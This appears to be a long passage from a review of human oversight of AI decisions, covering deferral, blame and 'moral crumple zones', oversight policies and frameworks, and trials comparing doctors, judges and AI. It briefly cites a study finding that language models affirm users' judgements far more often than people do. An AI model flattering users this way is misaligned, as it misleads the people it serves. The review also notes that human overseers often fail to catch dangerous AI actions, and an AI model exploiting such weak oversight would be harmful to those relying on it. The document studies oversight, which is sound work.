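Even a router that always gave the decision to whoever was likelier to be right would not settle who ought to decide. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, Sonnet and human raters judged which of two AI replies a user had preferred. Sonnet matched the user's choice on 53.4 per cent of the questions and the raters on 46.1 per cent. If accuracy alone determined who decides, Sonnet should decide for the user, even though users are right by definition about what they prefer.

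Deferral can also treat people unequally. Suppose a bank finds that its program predicts repayment better for salaried applicants and its loan officers predict it better for the self-employed. If the bank assigned applications on that basis, self-employed applicants would talk to an officer and salaried applicants would get an automatic answer. Each group would get the more accurate decision, but only the self-employed could explain an old debt to a person. A salaried applicant who was refused could reasonably complain about that, even if the refusal was correct.

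Defenders of deferral can accept much of this. The bank could route only the first decision and let anyone who is refused appeal to an officer. A hospital could reserve some choices for patients or doctors and route the rest. Both designs are sensible, but someone still has to decide which cases the router may handle, and they cannot decide that from the router's accuracy alone. The argument from competence is most convincing where people agree on what a right answer is and someone can later check it, as with cancer on a mammogram.

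### Who answers for the routing rule

Suppose a radiologist working under the MASAI rule reads a mammogram with a score of 9, misses a small cancer that a second reader would have caught, and clears the patient. The radiologist had a duty to read carefully, and may have done so, but she did not choose to read alone. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, had calibrated the scores, the protocol's designers had decided that only a 10 would get two readers, and the hospital had adopted the rule. Sánchez writes that a particular licensed clinician is accountable for an unaided diagnosis, while accountability for a decision involving an algorithm is spread across the developers, the organisations that deploy the system and its users.

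The rule's defenders could tell the patient that screening finds more cancers overall under the rule. That is a good reason for a screening programme to adopt it, but the radiologist cannot give it as a reason for her own reading, because the extra cancers found were weighed against the lost second readings by whoever set the cut-off at 10, not by her. They could have set it at 9, which would have given the patient a second reader and doubled the share of mammograms that get one.

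Someone also has to notice if the rule stops working. A new type of scanner or an update to the program could change what a score of 9 means. Once the hospital follows the rule, it no longer learns what a second reader would have said about low-scoring mammograms, and interval cancers can take two years to appear. The hospital could keep sending a small random sample of these mammograms to two readers and compare the results. That would use up some of the time the rule saves, and someone would need to be responsible for the check and have the authority to change the cut-off.

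## The case for holding institutions responsible instead of the person who signs

A radiologist who reads a mammogram alone under a routing rule did not choose the rule, but if she misses a cancer, her name is on the result. Critics of human oversight think organisations that name someone to oversee an AI system often blame that person for the system's mistakes without giving them control over it. These critics would first hold responsible whoever chose the system, set its limits and decided how much time the overseer would get.

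### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing to absorb the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor core melted. Managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters whose blockage started the accident, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. A presidential commission acknowledged such problems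 but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", and early headlines also blamed human error.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot needed those sensors, so it switched off and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. But the nose was soon so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the right action set off the alarm. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that ice could block the sensors and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

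American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish connects this to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed. The same could happen with a program that looks for bleeds on head scans. If the vendor sells it as advice that a radiologist must confirm, every missed bleed formally counts as the radiologist's error.

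Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer, and the manufacturer faced many lawsuits. The public heard of the accidents only after months of investigation, when it was clear that the technicians could not have seen the fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly where an accident becomes news at once and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it, as with the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash of 2018.

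These cases support the narrower point that an operator's real mistake can draw attention away from earlier decisions that made the mistake likely. She chose them to explain a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. They also do not make the operators blameless. The Air France pilots had enough information to save the plane. Automation has also made flying much safer overall.

### Policies that assume oversight works

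Governments may be creating such positions by law. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

He first asks whether people can do what these policies expect. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves every output. Discretion gives officials real power, but he cites evidence that they often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same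 risk score.

Policies that call for meaningful oversight don't define it but suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green responds that most officials in high-stakes settings are already free to disagree. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong outputs. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it, persists even after people are trained and told to check.

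If oversight does not work, requiring it does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew that the program made errors and relied on judges' discretion to contain them. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if scores do change sentences, the court should have asked whether they were good enough to do so.

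Promising human review also moves blame down the hierarchy. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the detectives had not chosen it.

Green concludes that an agency should have to justify a system before relying on anyone to oversee it. Green would rule out some uses however accurate the system is, because even a perfect overseer cannot justify a system whose purpose is unjust. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far rigorous tests support trust in the algorithm.

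| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

The agency would have to test how well people and the algorithm work together before using them in combination. It could start with quick experiments on members of the public, then repeat them with the officials who would do the job. It would publish the results and its reasons, and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Afterwards it would keep monitoring the system, for instance by recording overrides to see whether they differ by race. A hospital following this procedure would have its own radiologists read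 scans with known answers, with and without the program, before it counted their signatures as a safeguard.

Later experiments support doubts about oversight, but they don't support presuming that it always fails. In Anthropic's test, paid users refused fewer than one in seven planted dangerous commands. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people improved on an AI's verdicts when they handled only the sentences for which the AI's confidence was low. Green himself cites child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. These varied results are a good reason to test each arrangement separately, as Green asks.

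His alternative needs testing as well. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology. That precedent shows that public review is possible, but not that councillors are any better than judges at recognising a bad algorithm.

### Jobs that nobody designed

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after "men are better at, machines are better at", an old way of dividing work by listing the strengths of each. Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a person to make up for a weakness they notice in an algorithm, without considering how the two will affect each other. The three law professors disagree about algorithms in general. Price expects medical AI to do great good, while Crootof has argued that autonomous weapons will inevitably make horrific mistakes.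 But they agree that regulators often deploy people "sloppily", in ways that set both the person and the system up to fail.

Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for a "human in the loop". The person may be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, answer for the result, represent human values, slow the process down, preserve a job, or connect the system with its users.

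The resources a radiologist needs depend on her role. To correct errors, she needs time, the patient's notes and a chance to look at the scan before seeing the program's answer. To slow the process down, she needs protection from speed targets. To answer for the result, she needs only a licence, so this role is the cheapest to fill. A hospital that never specifies her role can promise patients that she will correct errors while paying only for her signature.

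Crootof and colleagues propose that lawmakers regulate the person and the machine as one system, citing the rules for railways and nuclear reactors as examples. For a CT program, that could mean setting both a maximum number of scans per shift and a minimum accuracy for the software.

### When nobody meets the conditions for blame

A moral crumple zone puts blame on someone who deserves only part of it or none. Philosophers have also worried about a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them could predict and control what it did. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither could have predicted, and then blaming either seems unfair.

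Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets and kills surrendering soldiers. Neither the programmers nor the commanding officer chose the target, and the programmers may have warned that the weapon could go wrong. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for such deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

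The gap is narrower than it looks if we consider the decision to use a system instead of a single error. Nobody can predict which bleed a program will miss next, but a hospital can know that it misses about one in ten, as the best program in the Stockholm comparison did. Whoever decides to use the program accepts those misses in advance, and can fairly be asked why the benefits were worth it and what the hospital did to catch them. This is one of the better arguments for holding institutions responsible, because they can foresee the pattern of errors, which the person reading one scan usually can't see.

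Meaningful human control is one attempt to close such gaps. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), research on it examines how much influence a person should have over an action and how aware of the action they need to be. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave an influential answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two requirements.

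The first is tracking, which means that a system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Doctors have good reason to treat a missed bleed as worse than a false alarm. A program tracks their reasons if its threshold reflects this, but not if the vendor raised the threshold to reduce complaints about false alarms.

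The second is tracing, which requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person, involved in the system's design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them answerable for its effects. Investigators can identify who signed, but that person may know very little about the program. On this account, having a radiologist at the screen is not enough for control, and a system can be under control even if nobody approves each output.

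### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Each condition can fail for a radiologist who reads head CTs with an AI program.

She needs access to the relevant knowledge. She has to know how to recognise a bleed and where the program tends to fail, for instance on scans blurred by movement or taken after surgery. Her knowledge has to be sufficient for the task, but it need not be perfect.

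She needs the power to change the outcome. She can correct a false alarm by rewriting the report before anyone acts on it. But if the program failed to flag an urgent scan and she opens it three hours later, a correct reading may come too late. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options" that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. A form for reporting the program's errors would also be a pseudo-option if nobody read the completed forms.

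Self-control means an overseer can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the work. She can lose self-control through severe lack of sleep, or because the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. A hospital that rewards her for how many scans she reads per hour gives her a reason to accept the program's answer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can make good intentions more likely by making the job satisfying, though they cannot rule out bad ones.

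According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with the necessary knowledge, power and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. A racist overseer of university admissions who deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour is responsible but not effective, because that person's intentions are not fitting.

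The link between safety and blame helps critics of holding the signer responsible. If a hospital denies a radiologist the knowledge or power to catch the program's mistakes, it cannot fairly blame her for missing them or claim her as its safeguard. But the four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. After a missed bleed, a hospital and a radiologist who both accept the conditions could still disagree about whether a one-hour training course had met them.

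### Oversight in three layers

No radiologist could meet the conditions for every risk a program creates, because some risks appear only across hundreds of scans. Researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law discussed this among other problems at a seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) describes a framework as the seminar's main outcome, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets it out in full.

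They define oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation must assign to particular people, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. A signature alone would not count as success. They then divide the work into at least three layers, with the head CT reader as one example.

| Layer | Who oversees | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The program's output for one patient | Override or ignore the output, correct the report, seek a second opinion |
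| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Patterns over weeks or months, such as clusters of overrides | Restrict or suspend the program, require retraining, change the workflow |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audits, reports of harm, use outside the approved purpose | Require retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification |

Suppose the program often misses bleeds in patients who have just had brain surgery. A radiologist who notices one miss can correct that report, but cannot tell from one case whether it was bad luck. A safety team that collects overrides from the whole department can see the pattern and stop using the program for those patients. If the vendor never had approval for that use, a regulator can act against the vendor. The safety team and the regulator can act only on problems they hear about, so the radiologist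 needs a quick way to report the miss, and someone must have the job of reading what she submits.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT. They found that the template helped clarify who was responsible for what. This shows that people can use the template, but not that hospitals using it harm fewer patients. In the head CT example, they also list obstacles that a template can't remove, including scarce resources, dependence on the vendor and regulation that lags behind the technology.

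### Oversight as a relationship between people

An organisation can complete every part of such a template even if its staff never talk to each other. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on one person's relationship with a machine. She draws on research that treats expertise as something professionals produce together rather than knowledge each of them holds.

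On this view, a radiologist's ability to catch errors depends partly on her colleagues. A trainee unsure about a faint shadow might once have phoned a senior radiologist, and both would have learned from the call. If a program reports a 94 per cent chance of a bleed, the trainee may not call. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the more affirming models. She worries that professionals who get used to such agreement will tolerate less criticism from colleagues. The study looked at chatbots, so its findings may not apply to a program that only marks images.

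Relationships with developers matter too. Radiologists can explain their work and help correct the data, while developers can explain what the program was built to do. Banks also includes the people whom decisions affect. One talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, summarised by Langer and colleagues, described how ordinary users have investigated and documented harms that formal audits missed. A patient whose bleed the program missed may be the first to learn of the error, so a hospital that makes it easy to complain gains oversight from patients as well as from the people it appoints.

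### Why someone still has to answer

The strongest objection to moving responsibility to institutions is that nobody may end up being held responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody can identify those who were responsible. As Elish notes, one of her examples was the Therac-25. The technicians escaped blame, but so many programmers and executives were involved that it was hard to see what part key individuals had played.

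Sharing the task of checking can make it less effective. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers. Suppose one named reader would catch 90 per cent of a program's errors, while two readers who rely on each other might catch only 60 per cent each. If their misses are independent, the pair would catch 84 per cent (1 − 0.4²), less than the single reader. Each would have to catch more than about 68 per cent for the pair to do better.

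A named person also has a reason to take care. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention and work harder to understand the case. But they note that accountability can backfire. If a radiologist has to file a report only when she overrides the program, agreeing is easier, even when she thinks the program is wrong. A hospital could reduce this pressure by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including those where she agreed.

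Accountability probably also works better when the person has a real choice. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. These feelings may not predict how carefully people work, but they suggest that putting someone's name on a form does not by itself make them feel responsible.

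An institution can be held responsible alongside a careless radiologist. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk, provided each had the knowledge, power and self-control to reduce it. The best version of the institutional view therefore holds more people responsible. The manager who approved the program's threshold would answer for that decision, the safety lead for unread error reports, and the radiologist for how carefully she read the scan. Even when all of them do their jobs well, the program will sometimes miss a bleed, at a rate the hospital knowingly accepted. The hospital would then owe the patient an explanation for accepting that rate.

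## Whether people and AI together decide better than AI alone

A hospital that has a radiologist confirm a program's findings usually expects the two together to miss fewer bleeds than the program would alone. The case for having a human decide depends partly on that expectation, which supporters of delegation and deferral doubt. Well over a hundred experiments have each measured how well people, AI and the two together perform the same task.

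### Augmentation and synergy

A person and an AI achieve augmentation when they do better together than the person would alone, and synergy when they do better than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with two tasks from an earlier study, in which people classified pictures of birds and looked for fake hotel reviews.

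| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |

The AI helped people on both tasks. On the hotel reviews, however, it would have been four points more accurate without them.

The comparison that matters depends on the available alternatives. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital needs to know whether doctors diagnose better with the program than without it. If the hospital could let the program decide alone, it also needs to know whether adding a doctor would improve the diagnoses.

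Experiments measure performance in different units, such as points, minutes or ratings. To pool them, researchers convert each result into Hedges' g:

g = (average of the combination − average of the benchmark) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction

The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around the average. Suppose people working alone average 70 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 75.3. Then g is about 0.53. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. The correction reduces g in small experiments, by about 2 per cent with 20 people in each group.

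### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026) built a system of AI agents that searches for experiments, reads them, pools their results and repeats this as new papers appear. Its run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The agents extracted 1,955 effect sizes, each comparing people with and without AI on one measure. Only 171 came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

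| | 2024 analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly older, non-generative systems | Generative AI |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Augmentation (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, people on average performed better with AI than without it, but the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, so the result is not limited to older systems. The results don't establish that synergy has worsened since 2024, because the intervals overlap and the tasks differ.

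The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. In the 2026 data, people gained much more from an AI that outperformed them than from one that did not. The 2024 analysis found the opposite pattern for synergy. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems in that analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, synergy will become rarer as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

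The kind of task mattered too. In the 2024 data, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They did slightly better than either alone on creation tasks, such as writing a text (g = 0.19), but only 34 effect sizes covered creation and that gain could be due to chance. In the 2026 data, AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, and the two performed about equally on creation tasks.

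Augmentation and synergy were also higher in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This favours an assistant that carries out steps towards a goal the person has chosen over an advisor that produces a second complete answer for the person to weigh. But the evidence is weak, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor separately without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

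### How far to trust the averages

The results vary widely, and for both averages more than 90 per cent of the variation between effect sizes reflects real differences rather than chance. The average of −0.35 is therefore a poor guide to any particular use. The synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments, and leaving out eight outliers reduces the loss to −0.20. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

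The benchmark for synergy is also stricter than it looks, because researchers identify whether the person or the AI is better after seeing the results. When the two are about equally good, whichever had better luck becomes the benchmark, so the combination has to beat a slightly inflated score. This cannot explain cases where the combination did worse than an AI that was far better than the person.

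AI agents did most of the work that people normally do in such a review. OpenAI models screened 15,495 records and extracted the data, and an Anthropic model rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions based on the full text. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose data it rechecked, but a sample that small cannot rule out such errors in almost one paper in ten. The researchers' own checks were equally small. The results closely match those from 2024, which is some reassurance.

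### Shared errors and missing feedback

For numerical estimates, there is an exact condition for when a second opinion helps. Suppose neither party tends to guess too high or too low. Giving the weaker party's estimate some weight improves on the stronger party's only if:

correlation between their errors < stronger party's typical error ÷ weaker party's typical error

In the example of a doctor and a program estimating the volume of a bleed, that limit was 0.5. If the program's typical error fell to a tenth of the doctor's, the limit would be 0.1. A doctor whose skill stays the same can therefore stop improving the combined estimate as the program gets better. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions of this kind and reports that current models do not naturally meet them on various real forecasting tasks. Prompts designed to make the models' errors offset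 people's had little effect.

Even when people and AI make different errors, a person or a router still has to recognise whose answer to use. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment often failed to do so, as did the routers that Shi and colleagues tested.

A more hopeful explanation is that experiments rarely let people learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, people had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback. Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither clearly differed from zero.

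The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers, with an effect size of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may become useful only after people see how often persuasive ones turn out to be wrong. But only 24 effect sizes came from experiments that combined explanations with feedback, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Many jobs also resemble the experiments without feedback. For example, a radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient whose scan looked clear.

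### Three trials with doctors

The argument about doctors and language models became prominent with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial in which fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as medical websites. Graders scored each doctor's diagnosis, reasoning and proposed next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

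The comparison was not quite even. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the doctors wrote their own, and more than half of the doctors had used such a chatbot less than once a month or never. GPT-4's score came from only three runs through the six cases. Clinicians had already summarised each patient's story, so the trial did not test whether GPT-4 could obtain that information from a patient. When Everett and colleagues later gave doctors a version of GPT-4 customised for the task, their scores improved, but to no higher than it scored alone.

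In a trial with a newer model, AI helped doctors more, but doctors with AI still did not outperform AI alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France, difficult written cases that included images. Doctors could list three diagnoses. Those without AI included the right one 37.2 per cent of the time. The other group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers. They included the right diagnosis 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone.

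The doctors lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice. In 178 cases, their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 suggested a right one, but they corrected only 85. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a mistaken suggestion. This does not prove that the doctors were good at resisting bad advice, because GPT-5 seems to have agreed with some of those 69 answers.

Before seeing any suggestions, the doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4 per cent of the time, well below the group without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew they would get help. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a fairer measure of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

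Written cases leave out the conversation in which a doctor decides what to ask. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In 140 consultations chosen at random, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors' three diagnoses for each consultation included the right one 74.6 per cent of the time with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11 per cent longer.

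| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (right diagnosis among three) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues (right diagnosis among three) | 62.3% | 74.6% | Not significantly different from doctors with AI |

The consultation trial was too small to establish whether doctors and the assistant together did better than the assistant alone. It also compared the assistant with doctors who had no reference materials, and at least one of the researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Doctors who could not see it gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47, so many of these errors would have happened anyway. The difference between the two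 groups was not statistically significant.

The AI assistant seemed to help most on hard cases. Accuracy rose by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 in the easiest. But the researchers defined a hard case as one that the trial's unaided doctors got wrong. Some of those doctors were unlucky, so the next doctors to see the same cases would probably have done better even without AI.

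### Judges who override risk scores

Bail hearings offer a test outside the laboratory. In many American courts, a judge sees a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime, then decides whether to release the defendant before trial. It is hard to tell whether the judge was right, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. This is known as the selective labels problem.

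Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by using a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature in 1,891 cases, and saw the recommendation of a scoring system, the Public Safety Assessment, in about half of them.

For example, suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the scores, the judge releases 750, and 150 of them offend while 600 do not. With the scores, the judge releases 740, and 140 of them offend while 600 do not. Nobody knows how many of the defendants who had to post bail were harmless, but random assignment makes the total number of harmless defendants about the same in both groups. Since 600 of them went free in each group, the number who needlessly faced bail must also be about the same. The scores therefore prevented ten errors.

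In the real trial, the scores did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Following the system automatically would have led to more errors than the judge made with or without the scores, mainly because the system would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found nearly the opposite in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that leniency would not be mistaken for poor prediction. They could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved because similar cases went more or less at random to judges of differing leniency. Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. When judges overrode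 the algorithm, 90 per cent did worse than it and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The better judges had similar experience to the rest and overrode the algorithm about as often, for similar defendants. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results.

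The two studies used different algorithms and different standards. In Dane County, among cases the judge decided without seeing the system's recommendation, the system recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent, but the judge imposed it in only 25 per cent. Part of the system's poor result therefore reflects its stricter threshold. Angelova and colleagues' method removes this difference. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the wider research and found similarly mixed comparisons between judges and algorithms. They concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

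Some judges improve decisions when they override an algorithm, but a rule that lets every judge do so also permits harmful overrides. A court could give more discretion to judges with good records, but it would need many cases to distinguish skill from luck, and it would have to explain to defendants why their judge had less discretion than another.

### What an average leaves out

Accuracy may be only part of what makes a decision good. A sentencing judge can consider deterrence and just punishment as well as the risk of another crime, so a sentence that looks wrong based on that risk alone may still be a good one. In medicine, a plan that leads to the right diagnosis may include far too many tests. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) describes a comparison of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models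 recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians'.

Average error rates can also obscure rare disasters. Suppose an AI alone makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and one of them is a catastrophe that does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors. The total harm is 49 + 100 = 149 units. Adding a person raises the number of errors to 60 but prevents half of the catastrophes, so the average harm falls to 59.5 + 50 = 109.5 units. The person is then worth having despite the lower accuracy, but only if people do catch the catastrophes. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, so a hospital should test whether its staff can catch such errors.

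People may be most useful on cases unlike those the AI learned from. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, give the example of children's wrist X-rays. Children's bones have growth plates, and programs trained on patients of all ages can mistake healthy wrists for injured ones. Programs can also perform worse when the hospital changes. Sánchez describes a program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when an outside test found it only slightly better than chance at telling which patients had the condition. A doctor who knows about growth plates can correct a misread wrist X-ray, but the sepsis program's poor performance would have been hard to notice at the bedside because it appeared only across many patients.

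AI cannot do some tasks alone. Sánchez reviews a trial of 685 colonoscopies in which a program marked suspicious growths on the live video. The program raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. It cannot guide the camera through the bowel, so the trial could not compare doctors using the program with the program alone. The 2024 analysis excluded such tasks because it required separate results for people alone and AI alone.

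Other tasks have no right answer to score against. Two good lawyers may write different opinions, and two good doctors may disagree about whether a small chance of cancer justifies an operation. Experimenters usually ask a panel to rate the results, but then "better" means closer to what the panel likes. When a patient has to live with the choice, a panel's preference for the AI's answer is a weak reason to let the AI decide.

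### An experiment that would settle the matter

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its radiologists should have the final say over a program that looks for bleeds. It could randomly assign head scans to a radiologist working alone or a radiologist using the program, and also run the program on every scan, hiding the results from the radiologists working alone. Specialists who did not know each scan's group would later establish which patients had a bleed. They would have to re-examine a sample of the scans that neither the radiologist nor the program had flagged. This one trial would give the error rates of the radiologists alone, the program alone and the two together.

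The hospital would need to decide in advance how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. It should test its own radiologists on ordinary shifts, after they have practised with the program and found out which of their answers were right. It should also add extra scans of rare but dangerous kinds, such as those taken after brain surgery, and report the results for these separately. If it was considering dividing the work between radiologists and the program, it could add a group in which radiologists read only the scans that are difficult for the program.

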